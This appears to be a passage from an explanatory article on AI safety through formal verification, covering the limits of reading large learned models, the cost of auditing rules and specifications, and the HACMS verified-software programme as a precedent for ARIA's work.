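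Another reply to the safety argument is that readable parts do not make a large system readable. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth discusses a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram is easy to follow because it has only five variables and a person chose and named each one. A program that learned a model of the whole world would have a vast number of variables, most of them unnamed. Commenters thought the essay's title too strong, but one agreed that learned probabilistic models and neural networks differ in readability only by degree.

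The numbers support Wentworth for anyone who hopes to read a whole system. A person who spent one minute on each of 10,000 rules would finish in about 167 hours. Rules can also affect one another, and checking every pair at the same speed would take about 95 years without a break. Automatic proof checking avoids much of this reading, because the program examines every step and people need to read only the specification and the assumptions. But the specification for a large system can also become too long to follow, and Ammann lists tools that help people audit specifications among the things the programme still has to build.

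The kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for could build on HACMS, an earlier American military research programme that produced software with proofs of correctness. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. This took a great deal of skilled labour, and ARIA's projects have to show that AI can make such work affordable for ordinary software. Success would be good evidence for the approach in computing, where people wrote the rules of the system and know them exactly. Electricity grids, laboratories and hospitals would still need their own demonstrations.
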